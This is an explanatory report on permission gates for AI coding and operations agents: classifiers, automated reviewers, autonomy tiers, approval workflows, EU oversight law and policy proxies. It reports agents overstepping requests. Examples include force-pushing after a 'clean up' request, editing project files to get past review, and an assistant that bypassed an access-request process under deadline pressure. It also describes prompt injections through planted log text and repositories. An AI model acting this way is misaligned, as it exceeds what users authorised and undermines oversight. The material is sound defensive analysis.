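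In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on cases of overreach when it also received the agent's prose and the tool results, which Anthropic attributes to the longer transcript and the agent's framing. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Because so much is removed from its input, the classifier can't check where a detail came from. Suppose the employee says "refund whoever paid twice yesterday", and the agent finds order 4471 in the logs. The classifier doesn't receive the logs, so it can't determine whether the agent read that number or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation in exchange for resistance to prompt injection.

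Claude Code has since restored the classifier's access to some facts by checking them itself. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, it checks whether there are any and gives the classifier the result. It also checks whether code is about to go to a public or a private repository. Because these facts come from the harness, the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's claims about them.

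*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a reviewer that receives much more information. The system executes the proposed command, records its effects, and gives the reviewing model the user's task, the history with shortened tool outputs, the command and the record of effects. It keeps the resulting state if the reviewer approves. This reviewer could notice that a harmless-looking command had also set something to run at the next start-up. Its prompt tells it to treat all the material as evidence and follow no instructions in it, but the model may still follow them. Auto mode's classifier avoids this risk for planted instructions that it never receives.

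The agent in auto mode still reads tool results, so a separate probe scans them first and attaches a warning to text that looks like an injection. The classifier also reviews any task that one agent hands to another, because the second agent's reviewer would otherwise treat the first agent's instruction as a user's request, and the task would look fully authorised.

### What happens after a block

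When the classifier blocks a call, the agent gets a refusal with a reason, which in most sessions is the name of the rule the call matched. Anthropic designed the refusal to include an instruction to find a safer path and not try to bypass the block. The agent then continues working, so a mistaken block usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

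That fallback needs someone at the keyboard. In March, Claude Code ended unattended runs that reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the agent now keeps working, but the blocked action still doesn't run.

The reviewer fails closed, so Claude Code blocks an action if the classifier's answer is unreadable. Anthropic now runs many reviews on its own servers, as part of the requests the agent's model already makes, and Claude Code also blocks any action for which the server returns no verdict.

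A user can lift some blocks in conversation, but only by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, saying "You can force-push" doesn't lift the block on force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history, because the user must also name the branch.

Anthropic later added hard denials, which no statement from the user can lift. They cover data leaks such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do this, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A hard denial takes precedence like a Cedar "forbid" policy, but a model decides whether the rule applies, so it fails if the model doesn't recognise the leak. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule.

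A company that writes its own list of hard denials in Claude Code's settings but leaves out the entry `"$defaults"` loses the built-in rule against data leaks. A limit that a user states in conversation, such as "don't deploy until I've reviewed it", works only while that message remains in the transcript, and Claude Code may remove the message when it condenses a long session.

### How often the classifier was wrong

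Anthropic published error rates for the version of March 2026, whose classifier ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | 10,000 | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overreach | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

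If nearly all of the 10,000 calls were harmless, a false-block rate of 0.4% means about 40 mistaken blocks, compared with about 850 if the first stage had decided alone. An agent that made 250 such calls in a day would have one wrongly blocked on average. The second stage reduced mistaken blocks by overruling the first, but it also overruled some correct blocks, which is why the miss rates rose.

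The 17% comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier allowed about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between roughly 9% and 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

The number of dangerous calls that run depends on how many the agent attempts as well as on the miss rate. If 20 calls in 10,000 were overreach, three or four would get through. The classifier would block the other 16 or 17, but even at a false-block rate of 0.4% it would also block about 40 harmless calls, so most of the blocks a user saw would be mistakes.

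In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had authorised it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes, the classifier treated the request as permission for a force-push, which the user had not mentioned. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

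In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness. They gave Claude Code 128 requests such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", in settings where other people's jobs were close to the right one, and judged each of the 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the request. Ji and colleagues caution that this figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose requests whose limits were easy to overstep. The result still suggests that auto mode offers much less protection when a request is vague and a wrong target is nearby.

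The classifier was responsible for only part of that result. Of the 115 unauthorised actions that ran, it had reviewed and approved 64. It did not review the other 51 because the agent made them by editing files in the project folder. When the usual command for a task was missing, the agent instead edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects. Few real projects keep such records in the same folder as the code, so the test made this route easier than usual, but the unreviewed edits still breach complete mediation. Anthropic has since updated the classifier's model and rules, but most edits inside the project folder still skip review.

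### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic had outside companies attack auto mode before it changed the default. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier against the attacks that had succeeded, mainly by giving it more context about the environment. When Apollo tested it again, the miss rate had fallen from 12% to 7%.

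Those two figures combine attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic and attacks it had withheld. The new version also improved on the withheld attacks, catching about half of those the old one had missed and missing about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic says the 7% should not be taken as a miss rate for ordinary work, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But without a reviewer, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or less than one attempt in 720. The models resisted nearly all of these attacks on their own, so the test could show very little about what the reviewer adds.

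The results for a competing product are more informative about reviewers. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time when it ran without restrictions and 5.83% of the time in the mode that uses OpenAI's automated reviewer. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the figures, so the 5.83% rate may be out of date.

Other attacks can still work even when every attack in a fixed set fails. Within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that he says succeeds against auto mode 80% of the time.

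### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review, a reviewer for its coding agent Codex, in April 2026. It differs from auto mode mainly in what triggers a review. Codex works in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. It can run shell commands inside the sandbox without review. When it needs to go beyond those limits, it requests permission, and a second agent answers in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this changes who reviews a request but doesn't widen the sandbox.

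*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automated review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer judged the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. In manual mode, Codex would have interrupted people 720 times.

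On synthetic tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overreach. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code or leak data, but 90.2% when the test also included deletions and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer allowed most of these extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block. Auto-review missed about 10% of overreach and auto mode missed 17%, but these figures don't show which reviewer is better, because OpenAI generated its cases and Anthropic collected real ones.

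OpenAI's reviewer sees tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can run its own read-only checks. In the shop, it could look up order 4471 and confirm the double charge, but it might also read the planted delivery note while doing so. OpenAI accepts some of the exposure to planted text that Anthropic avoids, because it wants the reviewer to be able to verify facts.

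Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

When OpenAI uses the reviewer itself, it keeps fixed limits around it. Its *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises companies to adjust the sandbox rather than teach the reviewer to approve more.

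### Relying on one model to check another

The reviewer is the same kind of system as the agent, so it could make the same mistakes. To reduce this risk, Anthropic withholds the text most likely to mislead the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues emphasise that the two have separate roles. The main agent is trained to complete the task, so it may treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, whereas the reviewer only decides whether one action should run.

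Neither response deals with a model that deliberately hides its aims. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or act inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check. They would add safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. Anthropic likewise regards monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary, since each can catch problems the other misses.

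How well a reviewer works depends heavily on the company's choice of model and configuration. Jing and colleagues tested eight reviewers on 160 cases, in half of which the user had authorised the operation. Two made no mistakes. Another approved 58 of the 80 unauthorised operations, and a filter built to detect harmful content approved 72, because an operation such as a refund looks equally harmless with or without permission.

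A reviewer can also look safe because it is broken. In one test by Jing and colleagues, a small model stopped all 80 forbidden operations, but in 58 cases only because its answer was in a format the system couldn't read. The system was right to block operations when it couldn't read the answer, but it completed only ten of the 80 permitted operations. Forcing the model to answer in the right format raised that number to 71, and every forbidden operation was still blocked. When the researchers repeated this test with some randomness in the model's answers, up to six forbidden operations ran.

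Adding a second reviewer may not help. Jing and colleagues also tested models on 1,215 requests from public examples for Cedar and another policy engine. The best model wrongly approved one request. Letting a second model veto its approvals removed that error but also blocked 171 legitimate requests. The policy engines supplied the correct answers for this test, so a company that already has its permissions in a policy engine has little reason to ask a model about them. The argument for an automated reviewer applies to permissions that exist only in what someone said.

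The objection closest to AWS's position is that a model's errors are a matter of chance. A model might block a leak in testing and allow a slightly different one the next day. Trębacz and colleagues accept this. They don't expect reviewers like theirs ever to provide firm guarantees, and they describe the loss of predictability as a tradeoff for rules that can take meaning into account.

Defenders of automated review argue that many users would otherwise have no check at all, because people who tire of prompts turn them off. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for those users, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that it is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the August study. He would rather run agents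 without access to data or tools that could do serious harm. Anthropic still recommends that users review an agent's actions themselves when it needs that access, as in high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

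## The case for autonomy tiers with human approval

Supporters of autonomy tiers argue that some actions could do too much harm, or are too hard to undo, to leave to a rule or a model. They want companies to sort actions by their consequences and leave the most serious ones to a person. Anthropic's advice that users review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves is close to this view.

One reason to require human approval is that some decisions need judgement. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, acknowledges that policy can forbid arguments known to be bad but cannot judge whether a permitted action is wise. An automated reviewer can consider an action's purpose, but an error rate that is tolerable for $38 refunds may be too high for deletions. If the reviewer misses one dangerous call in ten, a shop whose agent proposes ten wrong disk deletions should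 expect to lose one disk.

The other reason is that someone has to answer for the result. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Separating Capability from Permission* that an agent should have no more autonomy than its organisation is prepared to be accountable for. Reavis (2026) writes in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* that approving each action creates a clear chain of accountability. IMDA, Singapore's digital-industry regulator, warns that responsibility can become diffuse when several parties build and run an agent. It wants companies to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether that oversight still works.

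These proposals send only some actions to a person. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* warns that uniform oversight either greatly slows routine work or lets a serious decision through unchecked.

### Five roles for the user

The most widely used scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and names each level after the user's role. Its example is a user asking an agent, which has the same model and tools at every level, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

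| Level | User's role | What the user does | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, calling on the agent for help | Looks for reports while the agent suggests searches and summarises pages |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part | Edits the agent's plan, hands over the reading and keeps the data analysis |
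| L3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | Comments on the plan and the sources, and the agent makes the changes |
| L4 | Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck or needs sign-off | Supplies a password and confirms the format of the report |
| L5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs and can shut the agent down | Receives the finished report |

Approval requests belong mainly to L4. The user can specify which actions need approval before the task starts. Feng and colleagues point out that the agent may not reliably recognise a consequential action. A policy engine avoids this problem for any action that a rule can describe, because the rule triggers the request whether or not the agent recognises the action as consequential.

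Feng and colleagues define a user as the human or AI that requests the agent's services. An L4 agent's approver may therefore be another model, which would not satisfy anyone who wants a person to be accountable for the decision.

A single level is also a poor fit for the shop's agent, because the agent can read logs without human involvement (L5) but should wait for approval before issuing a large refund (L4). Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, leaves open whether one system should have one level or several.

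### Ability and permission

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability, but a company can't tell from their levels which one to choose. Zheng and colleagues, most of whom work at ExxonMobil's technology company, propose a procedure for choosing. They rate what an agent can do on one scale, the Autonomous Capability Level (C1 to C5), and what it may do on another, the Allowed Autonomy Level (A1 to A5). They compare this to an employee who is fully able to do a task but still has to ask first.

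At A1, the agent performs a single task when someone calls it. At A2, it only gives advice. At A3, it acts under supervision, and each action needs a person's approval, a way to reverse it or some other safeguard against harm. At A4, people set the goal and the limits but do not approve individual steps, even irreversible ones. At A5, the organisation delegates authority to the agent to run an operation within set policies.

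An agent's capability level limits its autonomy level, so a C3 agent can have at most A3 autonomy. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable and lower the permitted autonomy level until it is. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company should redesign the system before deploying it.

Zheng and colleagues describe two deployed systems. One finds gaps in drilling data and starts jobs to fill them. It is capable of C4, but the company holds it at A3 because an unsupervised job could corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could operate at A3, but the company allows it only to advise, because a sizing mistake can't be undone once the equipment is down the well. The paper gives no error or incident figures for either system, so these cases illustrate how to decide on a limit, but they don't show whether the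 limits prevented any harm.

Keeping the scales separate matters when models improve quickly. If the shop switches to a stronger model, the agent's ceiling may rise, but its permission to issue refunds stays the same until someone decides to change it.

The same number means different things on these scales. An L4 agent in Feng and colleagues' scheme asks for approval of consequential actions, but an A4 agent doesn't. Reavis proposes six levels, numbered from zero. People approve every action at Level 1, while at Level 4 they watch for anomalies and step in when something looks wrong. If a supplier describes an agent only as "level 4", the shop can't tell whether anyone will see a large refund before it goes out.

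### What the agent can reach, and what it can undo

An agent's autonomy is also a poor measure of how much damage it can do. In Feng and colleagues' example, an agent that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision, while one with many powerful tools may stop often for human input. They call the capacity to act "agency" and distinguish it from autonomy.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, turn agency into a second scale with five levels of its own:

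1. The agent works only with the text it receives.
2. It can use safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
3. It can read outside sources but not change them.
4. It can make outside changes that are cheap to reverse, such as saving a draft.
5. It can make changes that are costly to reverse, such as payments and final submissions.

On this account, reversibility is a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. A manager's approval does not make a deleted disk recoverable. Safin and Balta argue that the two scales constrain each other, because an agent that runs with less supervision gives people fewer chances to correct its errors. A company that wants to give an agent more autonomy should therefore usually restrict what it can access.

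It can also make the action itself easier to undo. In what Safin and Balta call write staging, the agent writes to a draft or pending record, and the official record changes only when someone commits the draft. Podala Narasimha applies the same idea to software operations, where the agent opens a pull request (a proposed change to a project's files) and a person reviews and merges it. The agent doesn't have to stop at each step, and nothing live changes until the merge.

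Judging reversibility is harder than the scale suggests. Safin and Balta describe a public body whose agent sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible department. They class the email as reversible because the recipient can correct a misdirected item. That is reasonable for an invoice but less convincing for a document full of personal details, because correcting the mistake doesn't undo the disclosure.

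Reading can be risky too. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) note in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that an agent can collect every record its credentials let it read, and can then leak a secret in an ordinary message. Safin and Balta consider a read-only agent suitable for high autonomy even under strict compliance rules, but this is safe only if the agent has no way to pass on what it reads.

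### Sorting the shop's tools

AWS combines impact and reversibility in three tiers. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and run without review. Notify actions are medium-risk and proceed while an operator is made aware of them. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible, and need explicit approval from a person. The shop could add a fourth tier, for actions the agent may never take, and sort its tools like this:

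| Tool call | Impact if wrong | Can the shop undo it? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_logs` | Changes nothing, but shows the model customer data and any planted text | Nothing to undo | Run alone |
| `issue_refund`, up to $100 | A small loss | Only if the customer pays again | Run and notify |
| `issue_refund`, over $100 | A larger loss | Only if the customer pays again | Wait for approval |
| `restart_service` | Interrupts customers for about a minute | The service returns, but some customers may not | Wait for approval |
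| `delete_volume` | Could destroy every order | Only from a backup | Never run |

A literal reading of AWS's criteria would require a person to approve every refund, because the shop cannot simply take the money back. The small refunds go in the notify tier because the shop can afford the loss, which it can also limit. If the agent may issue at most ten unapproved refunds a day, and none above $100, the shop can lose no more than $1,000 a day on them. The policy engine already allows these calls, so the shop only has to add the notification and the daily count.

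A restart is less serious than a deletion, but the agent has no information about what else is happening in the business. An employee may know that a large promotion has just started and that the restart should wait until evening.

The agent can't delete the disk even with a person's approval, because one mistaken click could lose the orders and the agent's ordinary work never requires deleting a disk. An employee who needs to delete one can use their own credentials. An approval tier would be easier to defend if the storage system kept deleted volumes for thirty days.

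The tier can also depend on where the action happens. Podala Narasimha would let an agent change a development system freely, notify people when it changes a staging system (a rehearsal copy of the live one), and require approval in production. He would require approval for deletions in the first two environments and forbid them in production. The shop could let the agent restart a test copy of the checkout service on its own, as long as the harness, not the agent, determines which copy it is.

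AWS recommends writing the tiers as policies at the gateway, because a list in a document doesn't stop a call.

### How an approval request works

Suppose the agent proposes `issue_refund(order_id="5120", amount=250.00)`. The policy engine returns "requires-approval", so the gateway stores the call and sends nothing to the payment system. In the design by Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda, the agent receives only a notice that its request is pending.

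The reviewer needs to see what the action will do, not a summary such as "process customer refund". Podala Narasimha proposes showing who made the request and why, the exact arguments, and a dry-run diff, a preview of what the action would change. AWS adds an impact assessment and the history of the agent's run. For order 5120, a useful screen would show the amount, the customer's account, both charges and any earlier refunds. The gateway should get these facts from the payment system, not from the agent.

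AWS also wants the reviewer to see the agent's reasoning. The reasoning can speed up the decision, but it can also mislead, so Anthropic removes the agent's prose before its classifier judges an action. The shop could show the reasoning below the verified facts and label it as the agent's account.

An approval decision has to arrive through a channel the agent can't write to. If a manager approves by typing "yes" in a chat where the agent can also post, the agent could have posted the "yes" itself. Millstone and colleagues require a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge, and they allow only an authorised approver to decide. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product developer Vivek Vuppala suggests that higher-risk approvals require something an agent can't produce, such as a biometric check or a tap on a passkey (a login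 key stored on the person's device).

Vuppala describes a test of an assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant access directly. An agent must not hold a credential that lets it bypass the approval screen, however well designed that screen is. In Vuppala's design, a separate service makes the change, and the agent never sees that service's credential.

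An approval should cover only one call. The gateway can compute a hash of the tool's name and arguments, which changes if any part of the call changes. If the manager approves $250 and the agent then submits $2,500, the hashes don't match and the gateway refuses the call. The gateway also marks the approval as used, so the agent can't issue the same refund twice. If the payment goes through but a network failure loses the confirmation, a retry should return the original result without paying again.

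Under Millstone and colleagues' rules, the approver can't edit the call or override a prohibition. A manager who wants to refund $200 instead must refuse the call, and the agent has to make a new request. This takes longer, but the record shows exactly what the manager agreed to.

The approval must also expire, because circumstances change. In Vuppala's example, an employee asks for access to a client's data but moves off that client's account before anyone grants it. The system rechecks her eligibility just before changing her access and pauses the request. The shop's gateway should likewise check that no colleague has refunded order 5120 since the manager approved the refund.

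If nobody answers by the deadline, the gateway refuses the call. AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer before falling back to a safe default, and treats approval without a timeout as a design error because the agent may stall indefinitely. Refusal is a safe default for a refund, since the customer can wait until morning. It is less safe for restarting a frozen checkout service, because waiting for an answer prolongs the outage. The shop should have a second person on call for restart requests.

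Finally, the system logs who decided, when and why.

The security logic of these steps is sound, but the full process lacks published tests. The prototype released by Millstone and colleagues can hold a call but can't resume it after approval, and their evaluation leaves out human approval. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements. A company can still test the mechanical parts itself, though these tests won't show whether the approver reads the screen. Vuppala suggests running the same request along the approved path, then with an agent that tries to act directly, then with a lost confirmation. Only the run with a real approval should change anyone's access, and the retry after the lost confirmation should not create a second request.

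### Before the action, after it, or on a signal

Of these arrangements, only approval before the action lets a person prevent the first harmful call. It also makes the agent wait, even when the call is harmless. Safin and Balta use the term "checkpoint" for a pause at a fixed step. The agent pauses there however confident it is, so auditors know in advance which steps a person will review.

Approving a whole plan at once, as at Reavis's Level 2, can reduce the number of pauses. A user might approve a plan to process a queue of customer requests, which the agent then carries out alone. But the user approves the plan before the exact arguments of the agent's calls exist, and a step such as "refund affected customers" leaves a lot for the agent to decide. The system has to keep the agent within the plan and let people stop it.

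Reviewing actions afterward suits the notify tier because the agent doesn't have to wait, and a reviewer can spot patterns that no single approval request would show, such as six small refunds to the same customer in a week. The shop can then stop a seventh refund, but it can't recover a deleted volume by reviewing the deletion afterward.

With escalation, the agent works alone until something suggests it needs help. The public body in Safin and Balta's example first considered having an expert confirm every email before the agent sent it. As the document classifier became more accurate, the designers dropped that checkpoint and sent an item to an expert only when the classifier's confidence fell below a threshold. This focuses experts' time on doubtful cases, but it misses errors made with high confidence.

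In Safin and Balta's definition, the agent decides when to escalate based on its own assessment, but an agent that has followed a planted instruction may not flag the refund it is about to make. Signals from outside the agent are harder to suppress. Podala Narasimha describes a circuit breaker that hands an incident to a person after repeated failed repairs of the same object, repeated policy refusals, or a change that doesn't improve the original problem. Claude Code similarly asks the user after three blocks in a row. Even these signals usually come only after something has gone wrong, so they are a poor substitute for approval when one call can do irreparable damage.

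### What EU law asks of human oversight

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the organisations that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. Providers may build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

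The people in charge of oversight must be able, as appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Article 14 does not generally require people to approve each action in advance. Its closest requirement applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

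*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads the article as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not that a person be present. It also notes that Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority. The power to override an irreversible action is worth little unless the person can use it before the action happens. This is a good legal argument for approval requests at the top of the scale, while later review may be enough for actions the company can undo.

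*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes pausing for approval as a direct implementation of Article 14, but adds that sending every action to a reviewer would comply with the law's wording and defeat its purpose. It may not comply with the wording either, since the article requires effective oversight and explicitly mentions automation bias. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight arranged in advance can also be compatible with the article. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) are more doubtful about the Act as a whole. They think it faces significant obstacles in governing agents, which were not in wide use when lawmakers wrote it.

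Most agents will fall outside Article 14. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents are not a separate legal category and that the high-risk requirements apply only to agents that qualify as high-risk systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) emphasises that whether an agent qualifies depends on its use, not its technology. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit assessment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Refunds and restarts at an online shop are not on the list. If the shop adapted its agent to screen job applicants, the agent would probably become high-risk, and the shop could take on a provider's duties because it had changed the system's purpose.

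The requirements are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them just before that date. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

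## Can rules be tight enough without stopping useful work?

Whether a payment is legitimate depends on the task. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked either to refund someone or to summarise an inbox. A rule written before anyone knows the task must either permit the agent's `send_money` tool, which lets a planted email trigger a payment during the summary, or forbid it, which blocks legitimate refunds. A cap on the amount, like the online shop's $100 limit, only keeps each theft small.

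Credentials pose the same problem. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a programmer who connects a coding agent to GitHub with an older type of access token. The agent can then use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository the programmer can open. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. In one reported attack, planted text in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token that could only read the one repository would have prevented this, but the programmer in the example next has to fix a failing build, which requires write permission.

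Researchers have tried two ways to keep rules tight without stopping useful work. One keeps the rules fixed but trims what passes between the agent and its tools. The other writes a new policy for every task.

### What a refusal costs

Rules with a low false-block rate can still greatly reduce how much work an agent finishes. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, replayed scripted sequences of tool calls under five sets of rules, with 45 runs for each set. They made a fifth of the eligible calls unsafe or invalid. Checking argument types prevented none of these violations, even with lists of allowed and forbidden tools added. Limits on argument values and on the number of calls prevented 59.7%, and the strictest set, which added approvals, prevented 68.1%. Successful runs fell from 16 of 45 to six with the limits and to three with the strictest set.

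The two strictest rule sets refused only 6.7% of harmless calls, but a task with many steps can fail at any step. The results probably overstate how much work an agent would lose, because a script, unlike an agent, can't try something else after a refusal.

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested customer-service agents that could respond when a call was blocked. In 50 airline tasks, fixed code guards on the tools raised the share of forbidden requests that the agent handled correctly from 86.5% to 96.9%, but cut the share of permitted changes it completed from 43.3% to 21.2%. When a model read the whole conversation before each change and explained what was missing if it blocked one, the agent handled 100% of forbidden requests correctly and completed 44.2% of permitted changes. The drop in completed changes therefore came from those particular guards, and checking each call does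 not inevitably cause it.

Kang and colleagues' own system gives the agent the next required step each time the user sends a message. It raised the share of changes completed to 58.7% and handled 97.9% of forbidden requests correctly. This guidance helps a cooperative agent finish its work, but it is only advisory. An agent can get past a block by immediately repeating the call, so a hijacked agent could ignore the system.

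### A ceiling that an agent's policy can only lower

Millstone and colleagues at Redpanda keep the rules fixed. In their design, Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), a proxy sits between the agent and its tools and applies two policies. The data owner writes the first, which sets the most any agent may do. The second applies to one registered agent and can only narrow the first. The team building an agent can therefore restrict it further but can't restore access the owner withheld.

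The proxy can do more than allow or refuse a call:

1. It permits the call, denies it or holds it for a person.
2. If it permits the call, it can narrow the request, for example by adding a filter or a limit on the number of records.
3. When the tool replies, it can drop records, remove fields and mask text before anything reaches the model.

Suppose an agent asks for a list of issues from Jira, a system for tracking work. The owner's policy permits the query `q`, returns at most `n` records and shows the fields in the set `F_owner`. The agent's policy adds a condition `t`, that the issue must belong to its team, along with a limit of 100 records and a smaller set of fields, `F_agent`. The proxy combines them like this:

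```text
query:    q AND t
records:  min(n, 100)
fields:   F_owner ∩ F_agent
```

Added rules can only narrow what the owner allows. An extra condition can't make more issues match, the smaller of two limits can't exceed the owner's limit, and the overlap of two sets can't contain a field the owner left out. The order of the rules doesn't affect the result. Millstone and colleagues prove both properties for the policy, provided that every call and reply passes through the proxy, the platform identifies the agent, and the proxy's description of each tool includes every field that matters. The proof doesn't establish that the owner chose the right ceiling, and it doesn't cover masks that search free text for patterns, because these masks may miss a secret.

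When the shop's agent calls `read_logs`, a yes-or-no rule leaves the proxy two options: block the whole log entry or return it with the planted delivery note inside. With trimming, the proxy could remove the delivery-notes field and return the rest, so the agent would see the double charge on order 4471 but not the planted instruction.

OBPE handles the choice over `send_money` by dividing the work among agents. The shop could register one agent that summarises logs and another that issues refunds, and withhold `issue_refund` from the first. This works if the shop knows the jobs in advance. An agent that does both jobs has one policy for both, because the policy depends on which agent is calling, not on what the employee asked for.

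### Fewer finished jobs, but more safe ones

Millstone and colleagues tested OBPE on 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, a system for managing IT requests. They ran every task three times under 17 combinations of model and safeguards, or 3,621 planned trials. The main comparison tested four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, with and without the proxy. The agent's prompt contained the same six data-handling rules in both cases.

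A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change took effect. Another model judged whether the agent had done the requested job.

| Outcome | Prompt rules only | Prompt rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| A forbidden change took effect | 5.5% | 0.0% |
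| Agent did the requested job | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent did permitted work safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt rules mostly changed the agent's final answer. They cut exact disclosures in the answer from 27.5%, the rate for an agent without such rules, to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the model almost as often.

With the proxy, agents did the job in 60.9% of trials, down from 79.1%, but did permitted work safely in 58.9%, up from 22.0%. The first measure could fall while the second rose because the first also counts jobs the agent should not have done. Most of the jobs done without the proxy involved a leak or a forbidden action, while nearly all of those done with it were safe.

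The proxy also made twelve of the 71 tasks impossible by design. Its policy denied ten outright and held two for an approval that was never given, and the agents completed none of them. They completed 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which the proxy trimmed something, and 90.0% of the five it let through unchanged.

Millstone and colleagues' main estimate of the gain in safe and useful work is 21.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.5 to 35.2. The table shows a gain of almost 37 points, but some scenarios appear in the test in many variants, and the main estimate gives each scenario equal weight. With a second judging model, the gain was 19.1 points. Under the same equal weighting, failures fall by 41.2 points rather than 57.4.

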